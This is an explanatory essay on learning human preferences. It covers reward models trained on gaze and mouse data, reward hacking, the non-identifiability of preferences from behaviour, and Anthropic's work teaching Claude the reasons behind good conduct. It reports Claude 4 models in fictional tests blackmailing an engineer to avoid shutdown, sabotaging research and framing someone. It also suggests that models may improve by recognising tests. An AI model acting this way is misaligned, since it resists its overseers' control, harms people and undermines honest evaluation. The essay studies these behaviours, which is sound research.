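A reward model is a proxy for human judgement, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, found that making a reward model more accurate can make the models trained with it worse. They used webcams to estimate where 59 paid workers looked as they read answers from chatbots, and also recorded their mouse movements. From 695 comparisons, they trained reward models to predict which of two answers a worker preferred. They then used the predictions to train eight small language models with a version of DPO. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, scored the answers out of 10 before and after this training:

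| Data for the reward model | Accuracy of the reward model | Gain in answer score |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | 55.5% | 0.12 |
| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Mouse and gaze | 64.2% | 0.19 |

Adding gaze to the mouse data raised the reward model's accuracy by 1.5 points but cut the gain from training nearly in half, from 0.35 to 0.19. That difference is about two standard errors, so it needs replication. Chang and colleagues suspect that the reward model fitted noise in the webcam data, which made the trained models worse at writing long answers.

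GPT-4.1-mini's scores are a proxy too. As a check, the researchers paid people to rate one model's answers to 30 questions. GPT-4.1-mini's scores rose by 0.47 both when the model was trained with mouse and gaze data and when it was trained with the text-only reward model. People's ratings rose by 0.38 with the first method and fell by 0.41 with the second. Thirty questions are too few for a precise estimate, but the automatic scores did not distinguish a change that people liked from one they disliked.

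In this experiment the reward models scored only a fixed set of answers. Reinforcement learning is riskier because the chatbot keeps writing new answers and can drift towards those the reward model scores too highly, a problem called over-optimisation or reward hacking. To check for it, Galliamov and colleagues scored every finished chatbot with a separate reward model not used in training. In one of their two main setups, the training rewards showed no clear difference between the methods, but the separate model's scores showed faster learning with gaze. The separate model can't replace human raters, since it matched human choices on only 69% of test pairs. Two reward models can also share a weakness, such as a bias towards long answers.

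### Why behaviour alone cannot identify what people want

Even a perfect record of people's choices would leave a deeper problem. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. They describe the person by two things. The reward function R states how good each action would be for that person, and the planner p turns R into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer knows only the result,

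p(R) = π

where π is the person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that every possible R is compatible with π, given a suitable p. The proof takes one line, because one possible planner ignores R and always produces π.

Suppose a person who compares chatbot answers always picks the longer one. At least four explanations fit:

| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| Long answers | Correctly |
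| Accurate answers | By mistaking length for accuracy |
| Short answers | By always picking the wrong one |
| Nothing in particular | From habit |

All four explanations predict the same choices. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to favour length, which would serve the person well only if the first explanation were true.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest of several explanations that fit the data equally well, as scientists often do, does not help here. They measure the simplicity of a pair (p, R) by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the goal and the planner gives a pair that produces the same behaviour and takes hardly any more code. Describing a person as competently seeking accurate answers is therefore about as simple as describing them as wanting inaccurate answers and always failing to get them. Some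 absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one, such as that people always want to do exactly what they do and never make mistakes. A realistic account takes a longer program because it has to describe each human bias and its strength.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept the usual reply that modest assumptions about human error can narrow the choice. People constantly judge what others want and when others are making a mistake, and their judgements often agree, so they must share some assumptions. In the example, we can rule out the third explanation by assuming that people usually get more of what they want than they would by chance. We can also assume that people make fewer mistakes when they have more time and information. Then, if the person starts to pick short, accurate answers after checking the facts, the second explanation becomes much more likely than the first.

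Preference training already relies on an assumption of this kind. The reward-model formula implies that people usually choose the better answer, and that their mistakes are random and become rarer as the difference in quality grows. If people systematically mistake length for accuracy, that mistake counts as a preference under this formula. Armstrong and Mindermann cite researchers who build specific biases, such as short-sightedness, into the planner and estimate people's preferences and biases together.

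This approach works best where people agree about what counts as a mistake, but they don't always agree. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after reading an argument for the other side. What a person judges after reflection can therefore depend on which arguments they have heard.

Eye movements have the same problem, because they are also behaviour. Frequent switching between two images helps identify a poor choice only if it is a sign of doubt. Papadopoulos and colleagues could test that assumption because they had also asked people how confident they were.

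### Training on actions and training on reasons

Developers can write down what lies behind good behaviour and train models on it, instead of inferring it. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Teaching Claude Why* at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They wanted to correct a fault they had found in the Claude 4 models, which in fictional tests sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

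The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples that resembled the tests, in which an AI had a chance to misbehave but did not. For a second set, they told the model that wrote the responses to think carefully about matters such as honesty, rules and human oversight, then removed this instruction before training. The AI in these examples still behaved well, but it more often explained why. In a third set, the user faced the dilemma. They could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule, and they asked an AI for advice. The AI's replies followed Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave.

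| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar cases, good behaviour with reasons | 29 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Ethical advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The second and third rows make the most informative comparison, because their situations and actions are alike and they differ mainly in the explanation. The result was similar when the researchers used exactly 8,000 examples of each kind. The quality of the advice also mattered, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when they left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each reply to fit the constitution better.

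Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehaviour. Training on cases like the tests improved the test results but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audit. The model trained on ethical advice did best in the audit overall, although its training examples looked much less like the tests. Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on cases like the tests, hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in very different situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on cases like the tests. The two models also differ in other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

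The researchers also tried selecting the training examples with a learned reward. They kept the responses that scored well with the preference model from Anthropic's ordinary training, and the result was worse than the 15% in the table. They think this preference model gave unreliable scores in such unusual situations.

Documents can have a similar effect to advice. Training a model on texts about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In related experiments, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

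Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical examples of good behaviour can adopt different values if they have first trained on documents of this kind that describe different intended values. We would expect this from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because the examples are compatible with many sets of values and the documents supply the assumptions that favour one of them.

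These results suggest that a model trained only to match good behaviour may behave well in just a narrow range of situations, and that training on the reasons for the behaviour can extend it to a wider range. They do not show that the model acts for those reasons, because the explanations are text that it learned to write. Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why their methods work. A model might improve partly by becoming better at recognising tests.

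A stated reason such as "using private information to threaten someone is wrong" applies to situations that the training examples never mention, whereas a fixation on a sentence contains no such principle and can mean interest, doubt or confusion. The reasons in Anthropic's experiments also came from Claude rather than from recordings of people. Claude wrote them to fit a document in which the company had already set out the values it wanted. The experiments therefore show a way to teach values that someone has put into words, while gaze researchers hope to learn about judgements that people have not.

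Gaze researchers could still borrow the testing method. Bondar and colleagues' model improved most on kinds of sentence it had not trained on, which is encouraging, but those sentences tested only grammar. A harder test would measure whether gaze recorded in one task improves a model's judgement in another.
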